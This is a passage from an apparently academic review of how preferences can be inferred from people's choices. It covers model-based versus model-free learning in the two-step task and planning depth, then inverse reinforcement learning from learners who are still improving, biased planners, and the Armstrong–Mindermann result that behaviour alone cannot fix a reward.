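| Rare transition, no win | Switches more | Repeats more |

Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a symbol after a win, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model, which takes a weighted average of the model-free and model-based values. The median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based, with considerable variation between people. These percentages describe how much each set of values influenced a typical person's choices, not the share of trials on which people planned.

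The model-free part of the fit fell between the two kinds of learner in the dentist example. People's estimates for the first choice depended partly on their existing estimate for the second screen and partly on the final result.

Researchers had attributed a signal in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, to model-free learning alone. Brain scans during this task showed that the signal reflected both model-free and model-based values. It reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. These results are hard to explain if the brain contains a separate model-free learner that ignores the structure of the task.

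### Misunderstanding the task

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that much of the apparent model-free learning comes from people planning with a wrong idea of how the task works. They came to this view after setting out to study habits and getting results that made no sense under either process, as they recount in the essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They suspected participants had misunderstood the instructions, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story that gave reasons for the rare transitions.

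Participants travelled by magic carpet in one version and by spaceship in another, with the same probabilities as in the original task. According to a 2018 poster with the same title as the essay, the median model-based weight was 76% with the carpet and 79% with the spaceship. It had been 39% in the original study and 27% in a later one with 206 people.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that always planned but had false beliefs. One kind believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of whatever came next. Another kind learned a lot from common transitions and little from rare ones. The standard analysis classified both as partly model-free.

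After a common transition, a win makes the second kind of agent much more likely to repeat its choice, but after a rare transition, a win makes it only slightly more likely to switch. When the two cases are averaged, winning seems to encourage repetition, which is the usual sign of model-free learning.

The argument shows that a model-free weight isn't enough to establish model-free learning, but it doesn't show that people never learn this way. When other researchers repeated the carpet experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, even after excluding participants who failed a comprehension test. Good instructions may therefore reduce the model-free component without removing it.

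People behave very differently when nobody explains the task. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simpler version without explaining its structure. From the start, people tended to repeat choices that had just been rewarded. After three sessions of 300 trials each, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning.

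Explaining the structure to people increased planning more than 900 trials of practice did. The researchers then explained it to 41 of the people who weren't yet planning, and 21 of them began to plan in the next session. Among 16 who received no explanation, only one did.

This study also tested whether people were planning with a wrong model. Three simulated planners with false beliefs fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. That counts against those three beliefs, although people could hold many others. In the first session, people responded in about 0.40 seconds after a common transition and 0.51 seconds after a rare one, which suggests they had learned which screen to expect but weren't yet using this knowledge to choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a similar gap between knowledge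 and choice by recording how people moved a computer mouse.

### How many moves ahead

The two-step task requires a person to look only one transition ahead, so it can't show how far ahead they can plan. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions but is quick to explain.

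The researchers fitted a model of a player who thinks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting position is. This player scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising moves first, drops those that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a feature. After fitting the model to part of a person's games, the researchers could predict 41% of that person's other moves exactly, well above chance.

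The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play the model found, counting both players' moves. For most people, it was four to six moves, including two or three of their own. Thirty people who played for five sessions gained about one move of depth on average. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and the researchers attributed about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

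The absolute depths are less certain than the increase. A version of the model that stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change gives lower depths, and researchers can't tell from a player's choices alone when the player stopped searching. The model's plans are also vaguer for later moves. van Opheusden and colleagues note that players' own reports and some earlier studies suggest smaller depths.

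People who have just learned a game probably plan less than experienced players. A model based on experienced four-in-a-row players searches about five moves ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) describes new players with a model that searches less deeply and evaluates positions more simply.

People can combine planning with learning from experience. Even those who plan many moves ahead need a rough estimate of what follows the last move they consider, and they can learn that estimate from experience. Someone on the sofa with a bad tooth who considers only tonight, and has no estimate of tomorrow's value, will stay in. If experience has taught them that the day after leaving a tooth untreated is worth about −5, they can choose the dentist without planning any further ahead.

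### The cost of thinking

If planning takes time and effort, it can be reasonable to do less of it. One account treats each further bit of thinking as an action that takes time and effort and whose benefit is the expected improvement in the choice. Thinking therefore has no benefit if it can't change what the person does.

Suppose the person hasn't yet worked out whether the tooth will hurt tomorrow, and thinks the sofa is equally likely to be worth −4 or +1, depending on the answer. If they choose without working it out, they will prefer the sofa, which is worth −1.5 on average, to the dentist at −2. If they work it out first, they will choose the dentist half the time and the sofa the other half, for an average of −0.5. Thinking is therefore worth 1, and they should do it if the effort lowers their reward by less than that. If the dentist were worth −6, they would choose the sofa whatever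 the answer, so they shouldn't bother working it out.

Consistent with this account, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found that chess players spend longer on positions where more thinking is likely to lead to a better move. However, some versions of the theory assume that people know in advance exactly how much a calculation will change their estimates, which they couldn't know without doing the calculation. Other studies also question whether people balance time against accuracy in this way.

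*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) studied the same trade-off with a puzzle in which people traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting gems without visiting any point twice. Heading for the nearest gem worked in some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and people had to plan as many as eight gems ahead. The paper explains people's changes in planning depth as a sensible use of limited mental resources.

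The same account gives another reason for the low model-based weights in the two-step task. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022), people have little incentive to plan in the original version because planners earn hardly more than anyone else. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that people relied more on planning after training in an environment where planning earned more reward.

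### When people plan

The evidence supports a mixture of trial-and-error learning and planning that varies with the task. With the same pair of probabilities, the median model-based weight was 27% in one study and 79% in another, so the weight describes a person in a particular task rather than a stable trait. People plan more when they understand what leads to what, when consequences come soon enough to notice, and when planning improves the result enough to justify the effort. They rely more on recent payoffs when they have to discover the task's structure for themselves or when each choice affects many later ones.

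It is less certain how much of this reliance on recent payoffs is model-free. Planning with a wrong model can produce the same choices, and people in the key-pressing experiments sometimes described planning this way. The distinction may not matter much for predicting a person's next choice, but it matters a great deal if someone explains the task to that person. A better explanation immediately changes the choices of someone planning with a wrong model, while a model-free learner's choices change only after new rewards.

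A person with a bad tooth probably plans, since most people know that toothache will follow the next day. Deciding each night whether to floss is more like choosing between Herrnstein's two keys. Skipping one night saves a few minutes and does no noticeable harm, but hundreds of skipped nights together cause damage.

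## Inferring reward from someone who is still learning

Suppose a researcher watches the Q-learner from the previous section, who stays on the sofa on evenings 2, 3, 4 and 7 and goes to the dentist on the others. This person dislikes toothache as much as ever (−5) but hasn't yet learned that staying on the sofa leads to it. If the researcher assumes a planner with correct beliefs and β = 1, the probability of each sofa evening is 12%, and that of three in a row is about 0.2%. The researcher can make these choices more probable under the model by concluding that the person doesn't mind toothache much.

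If the researcher knows the other three rewards, the best-fitting toothache reward is −1.9 after four evenings and −3 after eight. The estimate doesn't settle at the true value of −5 with more data, because the person never stays in from evening 8 onwards, whereas a planner with β = 1 sometimes would. It passes −5 after about 34 evenings and reaches −6.2 after 100.

### What early mistakes reveal

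The same mistakes are useful to a researcher who knows how the person learns. Suppose the researcher knows that the person uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and starting estimates of 0. If toothache were worse than −7, the person would have gone to the dentist on evening 4. If it were better than −3.75, the person would have stayed in on evening 5. The choices on evenings 6 and 7 narrow the range to between −5.25 and −4.75. After that the person always goes to the dentist, so further evenings don't narrow it any more.

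The learning period can also distinguish rewards that settled behaviour can't. Three sets of rewards fitted an 88% dentist rate equally well: the true ones, those of a person who likes dentists, and a shaped version. This learner would stay in four times with the true rewards, once with the shaped rewards, and never if they liked dentists. But the researcher has to know the learner's starting estimates. Someone with the shaped rewards who at first expected a day of toothache to be worth +5 would make exactly the same choices as the person with the true rewards.

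*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives a simpler example. One action usually leads to an apple and another usually leads to a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. An observer sees the choices and the fruit and tries to infer which fruit the person prefers. A softmax planner's choices reveal less as ε rises to 0.5, where they reveal nothing because both actions are equally likely to lead to either fruit. A learner's first choice reveals nothing, but their second does, because someone who prefers apples tends to repeat an action that just led to an apple. This is true even at ε = 0.5, when the learner is mistaking a coincidence for a pattern, because whether they repeat the action still depends on which fruit they prefer.

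Giles and Chan also simulated larger problems. In one, they chose four shaped rewards that all produce the same softmax policy. An observer who watched a planner 500 times learned nothing about which reward was the true one, but an observer who watched a learner with β = 5 was almost certain of it. In a 25-square grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner revealed more than the planner at β = 2, when the planner's choices were noisy, but less at β = 10.

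The observer in these comparisons had the correct learning rule. When Giles and Chan's observer treated the learner in the grid as a planner, 181 demonstrations barely raised the probability of the true reward above its starting value of 4%. The observer did much better with a roughly correct learning rule. Some learners update from their estimate of the next state, as in Q-learning, and others from the whole outcome. For a learner halfway between the two, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of assumptions about the mixture.

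Assuming a badly wrong learning rule can be as harmful as ignoring learning. Suppose the researcher thinks the person on the sofa updates from the whole outcome at the end of the next day. After five evenings, the researcher would put the toothache reward between −2.33 and −2.14, which would make the choice on evening 6 impossible. That contradiction would at least warn the researcher of a problem, but with a model that allows for random choices, they would attribute the choice to noise.

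### How long someone keeps trying

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that when Russell proposed IRL in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". They study this question in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and the situation never changes.

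The observer sees one run of choices but none of the rewards. In many good learning algorithms, the number of times the learner tries a worse option depends on how far it is behind the best one. An option half as far behind gets roughly four times as many tries. An observer who knows the algorithm can therefore estimate this gap from the timing of the choices. Guo and colleagues prove that, for two standard families of algorithms, these estimates approach the true rewards as the run gets longer.

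They also prove that, for any learner, the error in an option's estimated reward can't generally shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. A learner who quickly gives up on bad options therefore reveals little about how bad they are. Someone who tries everything at random for a fixed period and then commits to whatever did best reveals even less, because their choices show which option won but not by how much.

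Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's beliefs about the rewards, rather than the true rewards. On evening 3, for example, the person on the sofa falsely believed that staying in was better than the dentist by 1.5, which explains that evening's choice. The method applies to learners who choose each option with roughly the probability they assign to it being the best. The observer needs an estimate of the choice probabilities in each round, and infers the learner's uncertainty from how often they have tried each option.

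The method doesn't require knowing the learner's exact algorithm, but it becomes unreliable as behaviour settles on one option. Inferring reward from softmax choices has the same problem. If an observer mistakes a 50% choice rate for 50.5%, the inferred reward gap changes by 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it by 0.7. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

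### The direction of improvement

Another approach looks at how behaviour changes from one stage of learning to the next. Alexis Jacq and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that assumes each new policy improves on the last. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the learner moves in the direction that would increase expected return fastest, even if a step sometimes overshoots:

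θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = α∇ψ(θₜ)ω

Here θ is the list of numbers that determines the policy, α is the learning rate, and ω is the list of reward weights. The function ψ gives the expected amount of each feature, such as days of toothache, and ∇ψ shows how those amounts would change with each number in θ. The observer uses ordinary least squares to find the weights that best explain all the observed changes in θ.

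Suppose the person goes to the dentist half the time, and θ is the log-odds of going. The slope of the expected return is then a quarter of the difference between the two options, or 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. With α = 1, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5 and the dentist rate rises from 50% to 62%. An observer who knows α can calculate the correct toothache reward of −5 from this change, but one who treats 62% as a planner's settled behaviour will infer −3.5.

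The learning rate multiplies the reward, so if the observer thinks α is 2, the same change implies a toothache reward of −4. The observer can't always tell a fast learner who cares a little from a slow learner who cares a lot. Ramponi and colleagues estimate the learning rates along with the reward weights, and rescale the true and estimated weights before comparing them.

In a simulated grid, their method recovered the weights of four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner, which doesn't follow the rule the method assumes. Jacq's earlier method failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others. In two simulated robot tasks, their method found useful rewards from the second half of training. The researchers left out the earliest steps because they were too noisy.

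An observer normally sees actions and has to estimate the policy behind them. With 100 evenings at each stage, the standard error on the change from 50% to 62% would still be about 7 percentage points, and the person would keep learning during those evenings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups neighbouring episodes into bundles and estimates one policy for each. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more, so the best size depends on how fast the learner changes. The method then fits a neural network to the changes between bundles, which avoids choosing features in advance. It assumes that the learning rate is small and known.

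Both methods work only if changes in the learner's behavior reflect what the learner wants. In Herrnstein's key-pressing experiments, people who received a vague hint drifted towards the key that earned them less. An observer who took this drift for improvement would conclude that they wanted to earn less.

### Helping someone who doesn't know what they want

Mistaking a learner for an expert does more damage if the observer acts on the mistake. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person with a bandit problem. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the robot chooses either that option or another. Only the person sees the resulting reward.

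If the person already knew the rewards and usually suggested the best option, the robot could pick whatever they had suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose one restaurant is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 70% of visits and 0 on the rest. The person's first visit to the new restaurant is bad, so they suggest the old one from then on. The robot takes this as evidence of what they like and never sends them back, so they get 0.2 less per visit on average than they would at the new restaurant. A robot that keeps trying every option, but less and less often, can correct the mistake by giving the person more experience. This works as long as the person most often suggests the option that has done best so far.

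In simulations with four options, an observer who wrongly treated the learner as a noisy expert considered the true rewards less likely after only five choices than before seeing any. This happened for three of the five learning rules tested.

Assistance also depended on the robot having the right model of the person's learning rule. One simulated learner chose the best-looking option 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Over 50 rounds, a robot that modeled this rule correctly increased the total reward by 2.1. A robot that modeled the learner as a noisy expert reduced the total by 4.0, and one that modeled it as sampling options according to its beliefs reduced the total by 2.2.

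The best learners weren't always the easiest to help. One simple rule is to repeat an option after a win and switch after a loss. Someone who follows it never settles on the best option, but the robot can infer from each choice whether the previous one won, and use this to learn which option is best. With the robot's help, this rule performed almost as well as the best unassisted learner.

Lawrence Chan reviewed the work in a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He considers the permanent failure the paper's main result, but worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He also thinks a small application to real human data would have been more valuable than most of the other theorems. The work with Giles also lacks real human data, since it used only simulated learners.

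### Good actions without reward sizes

All the successes so far depend on knowing something about how the person learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell ask what is possible with weaker assumptions. In their setup, an observer sees a person's states and actions and estimates the person's reward at every step. With several states, the observer estimates action values instead.

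The first kind of person is a no-regret learner. Regret here is the total reward the person has lost by not following the best policy from the start. It has to stay below some function f(T) that grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If we count each evening and the next day as one step, every sofa evening in the Q-learning run adds 2 to the regret, which reaches 8 on evening 7 and never increases again.

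The second kind is a Boltzmann learner, who makes softmax choices using their current estimates. β stays fixed, and the estimates have to approach the true values quickly enough that the total error grows more slowly than T.

There are also three ways to judge the observer's estimates. The most lenient measures how much true reward someone would lose by taking the action with the highest estimated reward. A stricter one compares the softmax choices that the estimated and true rewards would produce. The strictest measures the largest error in the estimate for any action. An observer succeeds if the total error grows more slowly than T, so that the average error approaches zero.

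| What the observer has to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| A good action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Softmax choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Sizes of rewards or action values | Impossible in general | Possible |

For a no-regret learner, the successful method works as follows. At each step, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person did last time and 0 to everything else. Following this estimate means copying the person one step late, so it loses no more than the person did, plus whatever it loses on the first guess. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer has to make a first guess in each, so the limit becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The guarantee holds, but the "reward" only records the last action. It could help a machine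 copy the person, but it wouldn't explain why they act as they do.

The observer can't do better because a no-regret learner doesn't have to make any mistakes. Someone who goes to the dentist from the first evening has no regret whether toothache is worth −5 or −500, and behaves the same way in both cases. The proof uses two rewards of this kind, defined over two actions. The first is 1 for the action the person always takes and 0 for the other, and the second is ½ for both. They differ by ½ for each action, so any sequence of estimates must be wrong by at least ¼ per step on average for at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

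This doesn't contradict the earlier results. The no-regret condition limits how much the person loses but not how they learn, so it includes people who knew the answer from the start. In the Q-learning run, the observer could narrow the toothache reward to a range of half a point only because they knew the learning rule and the person happened to make revealing mistakes.

A Boltzmann learner always gives every action some probability, so the observer eventually sees all of them. The method that works is to count how often the person has taken each action and take the logarithm:

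R(a) = (1/β)[log p(a) − average log p] + constant

Here p(a) is the share of past choices that were action a, and the average is over all actions. The constant has to be assumed, since behaviour doesn't reveal the overall level of reward.

Early mistakes stay in the counts but matter less over time. Suppose someone stays in for ten evenings before learning about toothache, then goes to the dentist 88% of the time. An observer who knows β and the other rewards would typically infer a reward of −4.3 for toothache after 100 evenings and −4.9 after 1,000.

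The observer's error comes from random variation in the person's choices and from the person's own errors about the rewards. If the person's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate. This guarantee is weaker when the person rarely takes some action, and it covers only the steps after the person has tried every action.

With several states, this method recovers differences between action values, not rewards, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

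With only one state, the action that looks best under an estimate falls short of the truly best action by at most twice the estimate's largest error, so recovering the sizes of rewards already leads to good actions. The only open questions in the table's conjectures are whether some method can achieve errors that grow like √T without a penalty for rarely chosen actions, and whether the same holds with several states.

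### Whether learners converge

Both models assume that the person eventually does well, but they differ in whether the person's actions or beliefs must converge. In the Q-learning run, the person's actions become optimal, so they meet the no-regret condition. They never meet the Boltzmann condition because they keep believing that the sofa is worth −2.5 when it is worth −4, which adds at least 1.5 to their total error every evening.

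A Boltzmann learner avoids this by continuing to try the sofa, but they have to keep making that mistake at the same rate even after learning that it is one. Real people may become more consistent with practice. If β rises from 1 to 2, the person goes to the dentist 98% of the time instead of 88%, and an observer who thinks β is still 1 will eventually infer a toothache reward of −7. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* raises the related concern that a perfect Boltzmann learner has to estimate every value perfectly, which is unrealistic for people with limited abilities.

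Some people may never converge on good behaviour. Nobody found the best strategy in Herrnstein's 1986 key-pressing experiment, although the sessions were short and longer practice might have helped. If someone kept losing the same amount with each press, f(T) would grow in proportion to T, and the guarantee of 1 + f(T) would allow the observer's error to grow at the same rate.

Researchers often let people practise before recording them. Giles and Chan found some support for this, since treating a learner as a planner did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations. Practice makes the planning model more accurate if it leads people to the right choices, but it means their early mistakes go unrecorded. For decisions that people make only a few times, such as choosing a career, there may be no settled behaviour to wait for.

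## Separating wants from planning errors

Two people with a bad tooth are each choosing between an evening on the sofa, which means toothache tomorrow, and a visit to the dentist. The first values a day of toothache at −5 but gives tomorrow only half weight. The second values it at −2.5 and doesn't discount. For both, the sofa is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the dentist is worth −2, so with β = 1 both stay in 62% of the time, and their choices don't show which person is which. If today and tomorrow matter equally, the first person would be better off at the dentist and the second is right to prefer the sofa.

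A third person gives toothache a reward of −5 and doesn't discount future rewards, but thinks an evening on the sofa leads to toothache only half the time. This person would also stay in 62% of the time.

A researcher can separate some of these explanations by asking people to commit a day ahead. With the discount factor γ, each extra day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe people, a reward d days away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd), so the first day of waiting matters most. If k = 1, a reward tomorrow gets half weight and one the day after gets a third. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the standard example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

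The table shows how often each person chooses the sofa.

| Person | Choosing tonight | Committing a day ahead | Choosing tonight, knowing that toothache is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothache −2.5, no discounting | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Toothache −5, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 62% |
| Toothache −5, hyperbolic with k = 1 | 62% | 46% | 62% |
| Toothache −5, thinks it 50% likely | 62% | 62% | 12% |

Only the hyperbolic discounter prefers the sofa tonight but the dentist when committing ahead, and only the person with the false belief responds to the news about toothache. The person with γ = 0.5 is harder to identify, because committing ahead makes their choices slightly less consistent, and a lower β would have the same effect.

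### Inferring biases along with preferences

Ignoring a bias can make a researcher confident of the wrong answer. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1 whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly with each day of delay. A perfect planner would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

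After Alice puts off writing the paper for six days, an observer who assumes softmax planning is very confident that she doesn't care about it. When she finally writes it, the observer's estimate returns roughly to where it started, because heavy noise is the only explanation left. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Evans and his co-authors used the same approach as Bayesian IRL, but inferred beliefs, discounting and the amount of noise along with preferences. Their method also distinguishes naive hyperbolic discounters, who expect to keep to today's plan, from sophisticated ones, who foresee giving in to temptation and plan around it.

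In their example, someone sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A closer branch of the same shop was available from the start, so this route makes little sense for someone who just wanted a doughnut. A naive discounter would take it if they preferred the café, but not by enough to resist doughnuts a few steps away. A sophisticated discounter with similar tastes would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

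The researchers compared the method's conclusions with people's explanations. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut. In the second, 71 people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer branch or preferred the other one, and the method also ranked these explanations above temptation.

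In the third experiment, participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, the second time by a route that avoided temptation. The method gave a probability of 59% that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason this way, though it shows that many don't just count choices. All three experiments also test agreement with human judgement, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

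Other methods model different departures from perfect planning. Inverse rational control, developed in neuroscience, assumes that a person or animal plans well given beliefs that may be false, and infers those beliefs along with the reward. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan (2018) allowed for hierarchical planning, in which people combine familiar routines instead of considering every step. A detour may then result from a routine that doesn't quite fit the task rather than from a preference for the scenery.

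### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Each of these methods chooses among biases that a researcher has listed in advance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could do without such a list. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. The observer must infer both the reward and the planner from the policy.

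Even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which is the easiest case for the observer, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. As a result, whatever someone does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

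A natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they give three absurd explanations that are very short. Applied to someone who always goes to the dentist, they are:

- The person wants nothing and goes by reflex.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for going, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
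- The person gets a reward of −1 for going, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These absurd explanations are about as simple as a correct explanation can be. Any correct explanation lets us reproduce the person's policy by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

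A fourth explanation reverses the sign of every reward and supposes that the person plans carefully to get as little reward as possible. In the dentist example, this person loves toothache (+5), enjoys the dentist (+2) and dislikes the sofa (−1). Staying on the sofa with a toothache is worth 4 and going to the dentist is worth 2, so they choose the dentist. In the softmax formula, reversing the rewards and changing β from 1 to −1 leaves every probability the same.

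Introducing the medicine that prevents toothache exposed the false rewards produced by potential shaping, but it doesn't help here. With the medicine, the sofa is worth −1 to the reversed person and the dentist is worth 2. The reversed person picks the lower value, so they stay in, just as the real person would. Watching someone in more environments can't remove this ambiguity, because the reversed planner produces the same choices as the real person in each new environment.

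The last step of the argument is that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one study the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

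They call this step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. But the reversed explanation doesn't depend on it, since flipping two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether someone loves or hates toothache, even if we could use it to rule out the other absurd explanations.

Another objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. The results apply only to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or running a planner, in a few lines. Most ordinary languages can, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Penalising programs that take longer to run doesn't solve the problem either.

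*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with theories in science. If two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which is true. The difference matters for preferences because, although the reversed explanation predicts every visit to the dentist correctly, someone who believed it would try to help by giving the person toothache.

### Assumptions about what is reasonable

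People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, beyond a preference for simplicity, people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't establish what ought to be.

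Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. For example, if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the reversed explanation. It is harder to decide whether the person who gives tomorrow half weight is making a mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of a meal as the walker's real preference, so they count the doughnut as a lapse. Someone else could argue that the walker really wanted the doughnut on reaching the shop. Observing more walks would help predict what the person will do, but it wouldn't settle which of these wants should count.

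Evidence about the reasoning inside a person's head might help separate their wants from their planning errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but he has been betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to stay in. She might want to win money, and expect to win because of her cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read the program that produced her decision, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

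With a real person, we would have to know what the brain signals mean, which requires its own assumptions. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer might not be accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that researchers who misunderstand the biases in people's reports will remain wrong about what those people want. Reports are still useful evidence. If someone says "I hate toothache", the reversed explanation becomes much less plausible, unless they also reverse what they say.

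### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases without being given a list of them. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two assumptions. In one version, the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person plans almost optimally.

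Each task was a maze of 14 by 14 squares, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of person. One planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence about where a move would lead, and the other six were noisy versions of the first six.

When the rewards were known for 7,000 mazes, the network first learned to predict behaviour from them. The observer then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour in the other 1,000. When no rewards were known, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and the rewards together to fit the behaviour in all 8,000 mazes.

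The researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. These are averages over all 12 kinds of person:

| How the observer modelled planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with no known rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
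| Learned it with no known rewards and no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The version in that row inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better than the others when the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards. It predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. Good predictions in new mazes therefore don't show that a method has separated the reward from the planning.

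All five versions used a network that could plan only approximately. When the observer watched a perfect planner, it recovered 98% of the maximum reward using an exact planner and 87% using the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning reduced performance more than learning people's biases improved it.

That is true for the consistent people in their simulations. An exact planner that ignored all five biases still recovered at least 87% of the reward from each of them. This may be because people with these biases often still reached the best square, and an observer who knows that square can do well by going there and staying. But the planner recovered only 9% from a softmax chooser without other biases, and its average over all 12 kinds of person was 72%, lower than either successful learning method. The tests included no real people,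 whose biases probably differ between tasks.

### How wrong a model can be

No researcher will have a perfect model of human planning, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can, but only when the person being modeled is rather unusual. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

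Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. For any set of observations, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They change the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. For example, the person might favour pressing the pedal 37.2% of the way down but hardly ever press it 37.1%.

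The positive result rules out people like this by assuming that preferences respond smoothly to reward. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla popular again. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. In the dentist example, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time the person goes to the dentist. This bound is about 0.1 when p is 88% and 0.01 when p is 99%, so the guarantee is weakest for people who behave most consistently.

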